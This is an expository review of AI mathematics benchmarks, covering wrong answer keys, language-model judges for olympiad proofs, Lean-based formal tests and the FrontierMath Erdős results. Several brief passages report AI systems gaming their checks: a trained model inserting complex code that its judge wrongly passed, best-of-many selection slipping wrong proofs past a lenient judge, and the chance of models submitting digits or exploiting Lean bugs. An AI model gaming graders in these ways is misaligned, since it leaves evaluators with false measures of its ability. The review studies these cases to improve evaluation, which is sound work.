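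A larger audit used the same idea on MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder gave 5,406 MMLU questions to twelve models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all twelve chose the same answer, but it differed from the answer key. An earlier expert review had corrected 34 of those keys, and Yue and Vance found errors in 29 more. The other six remain unresolved. The models' shared answer was right in 61 of the 63 resolved cases.

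One of the questions asks what happens to US net exports and GDP when an American buys an entertainment system made in China. The answer key listed both as falling. All twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is correct because the purchase adds as much to consumption as it subtracts from net exports.

### Whether AI-assisted audits favour AI models

If a model helps to decide which keys are wrong, the corrected test may reflect that model's own mistakes. Because models often make the same errors, auditors may replace a correct key with an answer that several models wrongly agree on. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), a study of tests with images, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option in 64–74% of cases, compared with 26–27% when the researchers shuffled the questions. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*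 (2026) treats unanimous disagreement with a key as a reason to review it, not as proof that the key is wrong. Its researchers checked three science questions by hand and found independent evidence of a wrong key for only one.

Human review of every flagged problem largely removes this risk, and Epoch AI promised such a review before it changed FrontierMath. But reviewers who look only at flagged problems miss wrong keys that the models agree with. If ten of a test's 100 keys are wrong, the auditing model might dispute eight and give the same wrong answer as the key on the other two. After the audit, the model would get two points it does not deserve, and a better system that answers both problems correctly would lose two.

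The MMLU results suggest that audits can miss many errors. The earlier expert review had corrected the keys for 85 of the questions that Yue and Vance used, but all twelve models disagreed with the original key on only 34 of them. An audit that relied on unanimous disagreement would have missed the other 51, or 60%. Flagging questions when only some of the models disagree with the key would catch more errors but give reviewers more false alarms to check.

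This bias is probably smaller for FrontierMath than for multiple-choice tests. Two solvers who make unrelated mistakes can easily pick the same wrong option out of four, but they are very unlikely to arrive at the same twelve-digit number. Epoch AI recorded in September 2026 that GPT-6.1 Sol matched all 41 private keys in the corrected Tier 4, so few of those keys are likely to be wrong. A key could still be wrong if the problem's wording led both the author and the model to make the same mistake. Auditors could look for such cases by having mathematicians solve a random sample of the unflagged problems without seeing the key or any model's answer.

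Epoch AI has since begun to examine other benchmarks. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, announced a public series of audits called Benchmark Reviews in October.

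## Language models as graders of proofs

Valid proofs of the same theorem can look quite different, so an automatic grader has to follow each argument and judge every step. A proof's only error may be a single sentence in several pages of fluent, otherwise correct mathematics.

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, describe such a step in Gemini 2.5 Pro's solution to a problem from the 2023 IMO shortlist. The model showed that an equation held at one point and then treated it as true everywhere. An equation can hold at one point and fail at another. For example, *x*² and 3*x* − 2 both equal 1 when *x* = 1, but they equal 0 and −2 when *x* = 0. Human experts rejected the step, but Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, accepted it.

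Frieder and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were too weak to grade mathematics unaided. They suggested that people could annotate each problem in detail, and a model could then use the annotations to rule out some wrong proofs. They also called for studies of how well models grade different kinds of mathematics, which several groups have since carried out.

### How a model judge works

A model judge receives the problem, the proof and instructions on how strictly to grade it. It may also receive a rubric and a reference solution, which is a proof known to be correct.

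Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, print a rubric for Problem 2 of the 2025 USAMO. The problem concerns a polynomial of degree *n* with no repeated roots and a non-zero constant term. For some *k* smaller than *n*, every real polynomial of degree *k* that divides it has a coefficient equal to zero. The task is to prove that the original polynomial has a root that is not a real number. The seven points are for these steps:

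- 1 point for reducing the problem to the case *n* = *k* + 1.
- 2 points for showing that two of the divisors lack the same power of *x*.
- 2 points for deducing that a smaller divisor has two consecutive zero coefficients.
- 2 points for proving that such a polynomial cannot have only distinct real roots.

Two proofs of the last step earn full marks, one using Rolle's theorem and the other using Descartes' rule of signs. A solution with a flawed proof of that step can earn at most 5 points overall, and a solution that only works out examples earns no points.

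The judge returns a mark with an explanation, a verdict of correct or incorrect, or a label for each step. Testers often run a judge several times, or use several judges, and combine the results. They can take the average, the median or the most common mark, or pass a proof only if enough judges accept it.

*Beyond Benchmarks* describes a more elaborate procedure for the 2026 USAMO. Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted the rubrics, and the researchers substantially rewrote most of them, partly because some drafts excluded small variations on valid methods. The same model then put every proof into a standard format to reduce the influence of style. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each marked every proof and could run code to check calculations. If their marks were within one point, the lowest counted, because the researchers had found model judges too generous. Otherwise each model was given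 all three evaluations and marked the proof again, and the lowest new mark counted. The researchers then reviewed every solution by hand.

### Why the rubric matters most

Ma and colleagues tested which of these inputs help. Experts marked 435 AI-written proofs of 145 competition problems from 0 to 7, and six models then marked the same proofs with and without a reference solution and a rubric. The table shows the average size of the error, in points, for four of the models. The average signed error is in brackets, and a positive number means the model's marks were too high on average.

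| Judge | Neither | Reference only | Rubric only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 (+0.92) | 1.33 (+0.48) | 1.07 (−0.38) | 0.96 (−0.01) |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 (+1.03) | 1.40 (+0.80) | 1.02 (−0.18) | 1.06 (+0.30) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 (+1.50) | 1.91 (+1.29) | 1.14 (+0.15) | 1.34 (+0.63) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 (+2.58) | 2.74 (+2.45) | 1.30 (+0.42) | 1.36 (+0.73) |

The rubric helped every judge far more than the reference solution did. Providing the reference solution along with the rubric improved only o3's marks. Taking the median of five o3 runs with both inputs reduced its average error slightly further, to 0.93 points.

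Without either input, all four judges scored proofs too high, and o3 inflated the scores of the worst proofs most, giving those that deserved 0 to 2 points an average of 1.7 points too many. Ma and colleagues think that a judge with no rubric cannot assess how far a failed attempt got towards a solution.

The rubric may help partly because the experts used it too. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a different rubric for the same problems, its marks agreed less well with the experts'. How many points a partial result deserves is partly a convention, and a judge can follow that convention without becoming better at finding errors.

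### One proof or an average of many

IMO-GradingBench, created by Luong and colleagues, consists of 1,000 AI-written solutions to olympiad problems, each with a mark from a human expert. A language model acting as judge sees only the problem and the solution, and sorts the solution into one of four categories, from correct to incorrect. The best judge, o3, chose the right category 54.0% of the time, compared with about 25% for random guessing.

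Yet their own automatic grader, which runs on Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed closely with experts about which models were best at writing proofs. Across 14 public models, its average marks correlated with the experts' at 0.96 on the easier half of IMO-ProofBench and 0.93 on the harder half. Across 170 internal systems, the correlation on the harder half was 0.87.

This grader had a reference solution and marking guidelines, which explains some of the difference. The rest comes from averaging. If a grader's error on a single proof has a standard deviation of 2 points, and the errors are independent, the error in an average over 30 proofs has a standard deviation of 2/√30, or about 0.4 points. A grader can therefore rank models well while misjudging many individual proofs. But averaging does not remove errors that always go in the same direction, such as marking down unusual but valid methods. Luong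 and colleagues found that their grader sometimes did this, and that it also missed serious logical errors.

### Missed errors

For Hard2Verify, experts labelled 1,860 steps in 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. A step counted as wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked enough justification or depended on an earlier mistake. By this standard 58% of the steps were correct.

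Pandit and colleagues tested 29 automatic judges and found that the weak ones accepted almost every step, correct or not. The published scores imply that Llama 3.3 70B accepted about 98% of the correct steps but caught only about 10% of the wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted about 88% of the correct steps and caught about 79% of the wrong ones.

Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, studied how language models miss errors when judging proofs. One open model, GPT-OSS-120B, sometimes repeated the flawed reasoning and approved it. In other cases it supplied a missing argument itself and passed the proof as if the argument had been there. One of the researchers' remedies uses this tendency by telling the judge to repair the proof and to fail it if the repair was more than trivial.

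Instructions can also make a judge too harsh. Naik and colleagues tested six models with three sets of instructions, one of which demanded strict step-by-step checking. With the strict set, judges rejected many correct proofs, and GPT-5.2's accuracy fell by 27.3%.

Repeating the same check does not necessarily help. Pandit and colleagues combined up to 16 quick judgments from GPT-OSS-20B by majority vote and saw almost no improvement, but letting the model reason for longer helped a great deal. A vote removes random slips but not a mistake that most of the runs share. Varying the instructions works better. Naik and colleagues found 12 prompts that, between them, led GPT-OSS-120B to correctly identify the error in 137 of 140 flawed proofs, compared with 108 for the strictest single prompt.

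### Results from 2026

Language-model judges have improved since 2024, but the newest studies disagree about how much. Before those studies, Dekoninck and colleagues found that GPT-5 judged 89.3% of 292 proofs correctly, or 90.8% with a majority vote of five runs. The study's human graders agreed with each other about as often, though on different proofs. Only 36% of the 292 proofs were correct, so a judge that marked every proof wrong would have been right 64% of the time.

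The 2026 USAMO results are even better. The table compares three models' final scores after human review with the scores they received from the jury and from each judge alone.

| Source of the marks | GPT-5.4's proofs | Gemini 3.1 Pro's proofs | Claude Opus 4.6's proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final score after human review | 95.2% | 74.4% | 47.0% |
| Jury of three judges | 95.2% | 73.8% | 46.4% |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 95.8% | 74.4% | 47.0% |
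| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 95.8% | 80.4% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 95.2% | 85.7% | 66.1% |

Of the three judges, only GPT-5.4 came within a point of the final score every time. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave Claude's proofs 19 points too many. All three judges look accurate on GPT-5.4's proofs, but nearly all of those proofs were correct, so a lenient judge had little chance to give too many marks. The human reviewers were also checking existing marks, which may have drawn their own marks closer to the jury's.

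Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) reached a less favourable result in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*. They planted errors, such as an unjustified use of a lemma, in correct solutions to the 2025 USAMO to produce 48 solutions worth different numbers of points. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared difference between two graders' marks to the squared difference expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

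Two experts reached 0.76. No model reached 0.70 with a reference solution and a rubric, or exceeded 0.53 without them. Some smaller models, including GPT-5 mini, did worse with the extra material because they could not follow the reference solution.

The sample is small, at 48 solutions to six problems, and the test is deliberately hard. Each flawed solution is a correct proof with a few subtle changes, so it looks much like the reference solution, while a model's own failed attempts often contain more obvious errors. Together, the two studies suggest that a strong judge with a carefully revised rubric can measure a model's overall score on an olympiad but can still miss a well-hidden error in a particular proof.

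### What a pass is worth

The reliability of a pass also depends on what share of the submitted proofs are correct. Suppose a judge passes 90% of correct proofs and 10% of incorrect ones, and a weak model submits 1,000 proofs, of which 5% are correct. The judge passes 45 of the 50 correct proofs and 95 of the 950 incorrect ones, so only 45 of the 140 passed proofs, or 32%, are correct.

In general, if a share *c* of the proofs is correct, and the judge passes a share *s* of the correct ones and *f* of the incorrect ones, the share of passed proofs that are correct is

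*cs* / (*cs* + (1 − *c*)*f*)

The table shows what happens as the model that writes the proofs improves and the judge stays the same.

| Proofs that are correct | Proofs the judge passes | Passed proofs that are correct | Failed proofs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 32% | 0.6% |
| 25% | 30% | 75% | 4% |
| 50% | 50% | 90% | 10% |
| 80% | 74% | 97% | 31% |
| 95% | 86% | 99% | 68% |

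When a weak model writes the proofs, most of the judge's passes are mistakes, so people need to check those. They should check the fails instead when the model is very strong, because most of the fails are then mistakes. Progress near the top of the scale is also hard to see, since the judge would give even a perfect model only 90%.

A tester who knows the judge's error rates can correct the score. In this example, the true share of correct proofs is (pass rate − 0.1) / 0.8. But the correction works only if the judge's error rates are the same for every model. Pandit and colleagues found that judges caught mistakes by Claude Sonnet 4 more easily than those by the two stronger models.

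The first row of the table remains relevant as models improve, because people also give them harder problems. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, solved only 2 of the 68 Erdős problems. If it had submitted a written proof for each of the 68 and the judge in this example had graded them, about eight would probably have passed, including six or seven wrong ones.

Requiring several judges to agree makes a pass more reliable. If three such judges made their errors independently, all three would pass only one incorrect proof in 1,000, and 97% of the passes in the first row would be correct, but real judges share many of their errors. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) tested three cheap open models on all of IMO-GradingBench. When all three had to pass a proof, 85.5% of the passes agreed with the human verdict, although far more than 5% of the proofs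 in that benchmark are good. A majority vote passed more of the good proofs (91.2%) but also more of the bad ones.

### Judges that favour their own proofs

A benchmark's ranking becomes less accurate if a judge is more lenient with proofs by the model it is based on. The evidence for such leniency in mathematics is mixed. In Ma and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored its own proofs 1.42 points too high on average, DeepSeek-R1's 0.45 too high and o3's 0.09 too low. The o3 judge scored its own proofs slightly too low. Dekoninck and colleagues found that all but one of the models they compared judged their own proofs less accurately than other models' proofs. Favouritism need not be the cause, since a model that makes an error in a proof may well miss the same error when grading it.

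The 2026 USAMO scores suggest general leniency more than a preference for the judge's own proofs. As a judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro awarded 44% of the points that its own proofs should have lost and 36% of those that Claude Opus 4.6's proofs should have lost. With Claude as the judge, the figures were 22% for its own proofs and 23% for Gemini's.

Language models' preference for their own answers is clearer outside mathematics. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than other judges ranked it. Revealing which model had written each answer changed the effect by only about 8%, so hiding the names does little to prevent it. The preference was just as strong with a rubric as without one. Using judges from several companies is a more promising safeguard, as long as they do not all prefer the same style.

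### Training and selecting against a judge

Developers also use model judges to train models to write proofs. Training rewards the model when the judge approves its proof, so it also reinforces errors that the judge overlooks. The judge's scores can then keep rising after the proofs have stopped improving. *Gaia2* (2026) reports that a model trained on non-mathematical tasks learned to insert increasingly complex code into its output, and that the judge wrongly passed this output.

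Even the choice of a judge for training can carry over another model's mistakes. *QED-Nano* (2026), which presents a small model for proving theorems, tested possible judges on 438 solutions marked by humans. It also used a second test, closer to its training problems, that treated Gemini 3 Pro's marks as correct. A judge that shared Gemini 3 Pro's mistakes would have done well on that second test.

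A similar problem arises without any training if a harness generates many proofs and submits one that its judge approves. Suppose a model produces 16 proofs, all wrong, and the judge has a 10% chance of passing each one. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance that at least one proof passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%. If the benchmark uses the same judge, the wrong proof will probably earn full credit.

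A good judge can still help choose the best of several proofs. Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, then used different judges to choose the best proof for each problem. Their best judge, which had a reference solution and a rubric, chose proofs that experts scored at 4.14 out of 7 on average. A judge that could only answer "correct" or "incorrect" chose proofs that averaged 2.48, and always choosing the best proof would have given an average of 4.62. To keep the final score meaningful, a benchmark should use a different judge from the one used in training or selection, and have experts mark a sample of the proofs.

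### Human experts and new mathematics

Grading every proof by hand is rarely practical. Hard2Verify took more than 500 hours of expert work for 200 solutions, or more than two and a half hours each. Grayzel compared model judges on 200 proofs and found that two of the cheaper models agreed with human verdicts about as well as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did, at between a quarter and a hundredth of the cost. Experts also disagree with one another, so replacing a model judge with a single person does not remove all the errors.

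Model judges can now produce reliable overall scores for written proofs of olympiad problems if people revise the rubrics and check the doubtful cases. The 2024 complaint that no automatic grading of written proofs could be trusted is therefore too strong for these problems today.

Research mathematics is harder to grade automatically. *GTBench* (2026), a graph theory benchmark, had three people grade the answers to its 11 graduate-level proof problems because its researchers did not consider GPT-4o reliable enough as the only judge. Newer models would probably do better, but they would still lack the inputs that most improved the grading of olympiad proofs. When an AI system submits the first proof of a theorem, no reference solution exists, and Ospanov and colleagues point out that writing a good rubric without one is an unsolved problem.

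## Formal proofs and unsolved problems as tests

Lean can check a proof without a rubric or a reference solution. Testers can therefore use it to grade AI systems on problems that nobody has solved, as long as each problem is stated correctly in Lean.

### What Lean guarantees

Lean turns every proof into a long series of elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each step against the rules of logic. Commands such as `ring` only help find the steps, so the kernel should still reject a false proof if one of these commands has a bug.

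Testers also restrict what a proof may assume. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a large collection of Lean problems that Google DeepMind maintains, allows only Lean's three standard axioms. This rules out `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof. The kernel could still contain an error. Epoch AI assumes that Lean has some bugs, but expects them to let a false proof through only very rarely (*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026).

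A wrong statement is a much more common problem. Lean accepts this theorem:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem wrong_type (x : ℕ) (h : 2 * x = 3) : 4 * x = 7 := by
  omega
```

The claim is false in ordinary mathematics, because 2*x* = 3 gives 4*x* = 6. But the symbol ℕ restricts *x* to whole numbers, and no whole number satisfies 2*x* = 3. Any statement about all members of an empty set is automatically true, so the proof is valid but worthless.

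A wrong statement can also be impossible to prove. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 0 − 1 equals 0. The statement "*n* − 1 + 1 = *n* for every natural number *n*" is therefore false at *n* = 0, and a model makes no mistake by failing to prove it.

### Errors in miniF2F

Both kinds of error occurred in miniF2F, for years the standard test of formal proving. It has 488 problems, mostly from school contests and olympiads, each written in both ordinary language and Lean. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) compared the two versions of every problem and found discrepancies in more than half. They corrected over 300 of the Lean statements.

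Sixteen of the original statements were unprovable, for reasons such as missing brackets or the wrong Mathlib function. Far more were too easy. Ospanov and colleagues classed 88 statements as simplified and another 81 as excessively simplified. Some left out part of the problem or added a helpful assumption, and others covered only non-negative numbers when the problem was about all real numbers.

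They then ran five theorem-proving models on the original and corrected versions. The table gives the results for the 244 problems in the test half of the benchmark and for the 45 of those that had been oversimplified.

| Model | All problems, original | All problems, corrected | The 45 problems, original | The 45 problems, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-V2 | 82.0% | 74.2% | 42 | 36 |
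| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 73.4% | 68.1% | 37 | 27 |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-7B | 65.2% | 59.0% | 33 | 24 |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 58.2% | 48.4% | 33 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL | 50.0% | 41.0% | 21 | 10 |

Every score fell, and the models' ranking stayed the same. However, the easy statements had obscured some differences between models. Kimina-Prover and Goedel-Prover-SFT each proved 33 of the 45 oversimplified statements, but Kimina-Prover proved almost twice as many of the corrected ones as Goedel-Prover-SFT did.

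Thirteen of the unprovable statements were in the test half, so no system could have scored above 94.7% on it. *Formal Conjectures* reports that leading systems now solve more than 99% of miniF2F, presumably in repaired versions, so the benchmark is saturated.

Wrong statements are a greater danger when the AI system writes them itself. Ospanov and colleagues also tested pairs of models in which one translated the problem from ordinary language into Lean and the other proved the result. With the best pair, Lean accepted proofs for 77.5% of the original test problems, but the score fell to 49.2% when the researchers excluded proofs of oversimplified problems. On the corrected benchmark, the same pair scored 69.7% with the same exclusion.

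Checking a translation brings back the problem of unreliable graders, because Lean cannot compare its own code with an English sentence. Herald, a translation model, had a reported accuracy of about 97% when judged by a language model, but Lean experts accepted only about 66% of its translations. The judge had accepted translations with small differences that changed the meaning. It could also be too strict, accepting 58.6% of another translation model's output when that model had one attempt at each test problem, while the experts accepted 88.1%.

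### What else a formal score measures

A model that proves a theorem in Lean needs skills that a mathematician writing on paper does not. One of them is knowing Lean's automatic commands. The following code proves that *a*² + *b*² is at least 2*ab* for all real numbers:

```lean
import Mathlib

example (a b : ℝ) : a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 ≥ 2 * a * b := by
  nlinarith [sq_nonneg (a - b)]
```

The hint in brackets is the fact that (*a* − *b*)² is never negative, and the command `nlinarith` does the remaining algebra. Early theorem-proving models relied heavily on such commands, according to Ospanov and colleagues, and the longest proof Goedel-Prover wrote for miniF2F had only about ten lines. A good score on short contest problems could therefore come partly from knowing which command to try. This objection is weaker for newer systems. Kimina-Prover could already write proofs of a few hundred lines,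 which takes much more than choosing the right command.

Access to Lean during the test also raises scores considerably. *Formal Conjectures* reports results on 100 statements that mathematicians have already settled. Without tools, Claude Opus 5 proved 38.6% of them in Lean, Claude Sonnet 5 27.7% and GPT-5.6 Luna 26.5%. When the models could run Lean, read its error messages and try again, their scores rose to 68%, 59% and 62%. The same models took both tests, so the lower scores without tools reflect in large part the difficulty of writing correct code on the first attempt.

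Mathlib's gaps are harder to overcome. A written proof can cite a known theorem in one line, but a Lean proof can do so only if someone has already formalized that theorem. In May 2026 an OpenAI model found a counterexample to a 1946 conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) calls it the first historically significant proof from an AI model. The written proof was 18 pages long. Epoch AI notes that a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep theorem that Mathlib lacked.

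The gaps also limit which problems can appear in a test. More than half of the 7,559 statements in Formal Conjectures are from number theory and combinatorics, while 180 are from algebraic geometry. The maintainers have written 251 files of extra definitions and lemmas to extend the range of problems.

Frieder and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that near-duplicates in the libraries can make a test too easy. Mathlib contains many facts in two forms, one for multiplication and one for addition. If a tester divides the library at random into training and test material, a model may be trained on the proof that *ab* = *ac* implies *b* = *c* in a group and then tested on the additive version, which it can prove by copying the first proof and changing the names.

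Half of the 100 settled statements from Formal Conjectures are sanity checks, basic facts about definitions, or textbook results. Most statements of these kinds have a public proof in the same collection, and if these 50 are typical, about 46 have one. The testers hid these proofs during the test, but models may have seen them in training. A newer set of 100 contains only research results without a formal proof.

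### Why testers use unsolved problems

An unsolved problem has no full solution for a model to copy, although the model may still combine results from the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom also argue that success on such problems directly measures whether AI can extend mathematical knowledge. A score on problems with known answers measures this only indirectly.

Two examples show how such problems can be graded. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured, among other things, that no four positive fifth powers add up to another fifth power. In 1966 a computer search by Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin found that

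27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

The numbers were hard to find, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that both sides of the equation equal 61,917,364,224. Before 1966, a benchmark could have used this problem and graded answers with a one-line program.

Fermat's Last Theorem implies that no *two* positive fifth powers add up to another fifth power, but checking examples can't establish this. A solver has to prove it for infinitely many cases, and a grader has to check that proof.

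### Checkable objects

HorizonMath and FrontierMath: Open Problems contain problems of the first type, in which the answer is an object that a program can check. HorizonMath has more than 100 problems, most of them unsolved. Some require constructing an object not known to exist, others require improving on the best known value of some quantity, and the rest require finding an exact formula for a number that mathematicians know only as a decimal.

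A solved problem of this last kind is to find an exact formula for the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …, which is about 1.644934. Euler found that it equals π²/6. A program can check such a formula against hundreds of digits of the true value, but a match does not prove the formula, and HorizonMath treats the formulas it accepts as conjectures. A model could also cheat by submitting the digits instead of a formula. HorizonMath uses a model judge to reject such answers, so it still depends on the kind of grader that a numerical check was meant to avoid.

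Epoch AI announced the first 14 problems of *FrontierMath: Open Problems* in January 2026, and the collection later grew to 50. Mathematicians contributed problems from their own research and rated how important a solution would be, from moderately interesting to a breakthrough. They guessed that the best-qualified person would need between one week and ten years of full-time work, depending on the problem, for an even chance of solving it.

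One of the problems is to find a polynomial of degree 23 with whole-number coefficients whose roots have a particular pattern of symmetries, the Mathieu group M₂₃. Mathematicians believe that such a polynomial exists but have not found one. A program can quickly check a candidate.

Other problems require a construction that works for every whole number. The model submits an algorithm, and the program runs it on selected numbers for which no construction is known. Success on those numbers is strong evidence that the algorithm always works, but it leaves infinitely many cases unchecked.

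The greatest weakness of this approach is that the object may not exist. A model that proved this would have made a real discovery but would receive no credit. Sometimes the object exists but is too large for the program to check. Adamczewski and Bloom report an estimate that 10–40% of the 50 problems in FrontierMath: Open Problems are unsolvable in the required form, so a perfect solver would find only 60–90% of the objects.

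Epoch AI tried to limit the number of unsolvable problems by favouring those that their contributors thought at least 80% likely to be solvable. It also left out searches for exceptions to conjectures that most mathematicians believe. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If it is true, every model would fail to find an exception, however capable it was.

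Each problem needs its own checking program, which takes work to write and can be wrong. Epoch AI removed two problems in July 2026 because their checking programs might not have recognized correct solutions. It also planned to remove each problem after someone solved it, so the collection cannot give a stable score for comparing models. The collection can still show whether AI has solved any problem of a given importance.

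In January 2026 Epoch AI decided against using Lean for these problems. It said that Lean didn't cover some areas of mathematics, that a solution might need concepts nobody had formalized, and that models could exploit bugs. By August it had also built a Lean benchmark.

### Proof or disproof in Lean

A Lean benchmark can include general claims like Fermat's Last Theorem if the library has the definitions needed to state them. It can also include false conjectures, because a model can get full credit for disproving them. A model can't get credit for a statement that Lean's axioms can neither prove nor disprove.

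Formal Conjectures is the main source of such statements. Of its 7,559 entries, 1,642 are unsolved problems and 2,923 are research results that mathematicians have proved on paper. The rest are supporting statements, mostly short tests of whether a definition is correct. If a model can disprove an easy known fact, one of the definitions is probably wrong.

Unsolved problems are especially hard to state correctly, because no existing proof can reveal a mistake. The maintainers have fixed 291 unfaithful statements so far. They trace some of these errors to the source rather than the translation. One Erdős problem about the values of a polynomial needed several extra conditions, which people noticed only when they tried to write it in Lean.

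Theorem-proving systems help find these faults. The maintainers regularly run Google DeepMind's AlphaProof on the whole collection and inspect what it proves or disproves, and most of its successes reveal a faulty statement. A later audit of the 100 settled statements used for testing found at least 14 unfaithful ones. Seven of these were still valid problems of similar or greater difficulty, four were unprovable, and three were weaker than intended. A perfect solver would therefore score 96%, and at most three of its successes would be for a weaker claim.

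The maintainers also chose a fixed set of 100 unsolved statements for comparing models. By definition, every system started at 0%. Seventeen of the statements have since changed status, including three that had already been settled in the literature without the maintainers knowing. "Unsolved" can therefore mean only that nobody involved knows of a solution.

Writing the statements in advance also prevents them from being fitted to an announced solution. When an AI system supplies both a result and its Lean statement, outsiders have to check that the statement is fair. In 2026 people confirmed an announced counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about polynomial maps, by proving it against a statement that was in Formal Conjectures before the announcement.

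### FrontierMath Erdős

FrontierMath Erdős combines unsolved problems, Lean and a fixed budget. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester, who runs the website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose the questions. He had previously criticized using the website as a benchmark, because its problems range from famous conjectures to obscure questions that nobody had seriously tried. He picked the problems that seemed hardest and most interesting from the 652 listed as unsolved in August 2026. Each had to be hard and interesting enough that a person who solved it could publish the solution in a high-level journal.

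The selection contains 68 conjectures from 65 problems. One problem, which appears three times, is to find the smallest number of colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points one unit apart have the same colour. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, if it has a definite value, so the benchmark has a conjecture for each. A solver can prove at most one of the three and must disprove the others.

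Fifty of the Lean statements come from Formal Conjectures. AI systems translated the remaining 18, and Bloom reviewed them. The benchmark's checker rejects any submission that alters the conjecture or relies on extra assumptions.

Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It can write and run programs, test its Lean code and delegate work to copies of itself. It has no internet access but can search a collection of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier.

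At the launch on 1 September 2026, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures, for a score of 3%. Two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0%, as did Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. Astra disproved problem 74 for $218 and proved problem 126 for $247. The whole run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solution.

Astra also disproved problem 1 during this run, but only because Adamczewski and Bloom had calculated its costs using another model's lower prices. At Astra's actual prices the solution cost $405, which was over budget, so they did not count it in the score.

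Problem 1 is about sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different total. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured in 1931 that the largest member of such a set with *n* members is at least a fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra showed that no fixed fraction works.

Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and different settings. The table includes the original run.

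| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, so the three extra solutions cost about ten times as much as the first two. Announcing five solved Erdős problems would have sounded more impressive than reporting a score of 3%, although the model was the same.

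A score of 0% is also less precise than it looks, because a model with a true success rate of 4% would fail on all 68 conjectures about one time in sixteen. But Astra's lead over the other four models is probably real, because it solved problems 74 and 126 every time. If the others had a 50% chance of solving each of these, they would fail all eight attempts only one time in 256.

The benchmark began to go out of date almost immediately. By 29 October 2026, 17 of Adamczewski and Bloom's 68 conjectures had been solved. Many of these solutions came from outside the benchmark and do not count towards any model's score. No model tested by then had training data from after June 2026, so none could have learned the solutions in training.

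When testing a later model, Epoch AI can remove the conjectures solved before that model's knowledge cutoff and compare all models on the rest. This keeps the test fair but makes the scores hard to interpret. If a new model's training data included all 17 solutions, only the 51 conjectures that nobody had solved would remain. Astra's score would then fall from 3% to 0%, because the two conjectures it solved would be among those removed.

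### Tao's criticisms of announced successes

FrontierMath Erdős is partly a response to Terence Tao's 2026 lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians. Tao observed that most evidence of AI success on open problems had not come from "controlled scientific conditions". He objected to unreported failures, undisclosed costs and unknown amounts of human help, and said it was hard to tell how much of a solution was already in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom added that nobody systematically tried different models on the same problems.

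A list of successes that leaves out failures has no denominator, as Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath: Open Problems* notes, so readers can't work out how often a system succeeds. Solving ten problems out of 20 would show that a system is reliable, while solving ten out of 10,000 would show that such successes are rare.

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 is a good test of these criticisms. The company published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems from many areas of mathematics, all produced by an unreleased model. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promised details of how the company had obtained them, after consulting an independent advisory group of mathematicians.

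OpenAI disclosed more about failures than earlier announcements did. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The model therefore produced publishable results on about 9% of them, or 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27%. The claimed full solutions therefore cover about 6% of the problems attempted. This rate is hard to compare with Astra's 3% on the Erdős conjectures because the problems were different.

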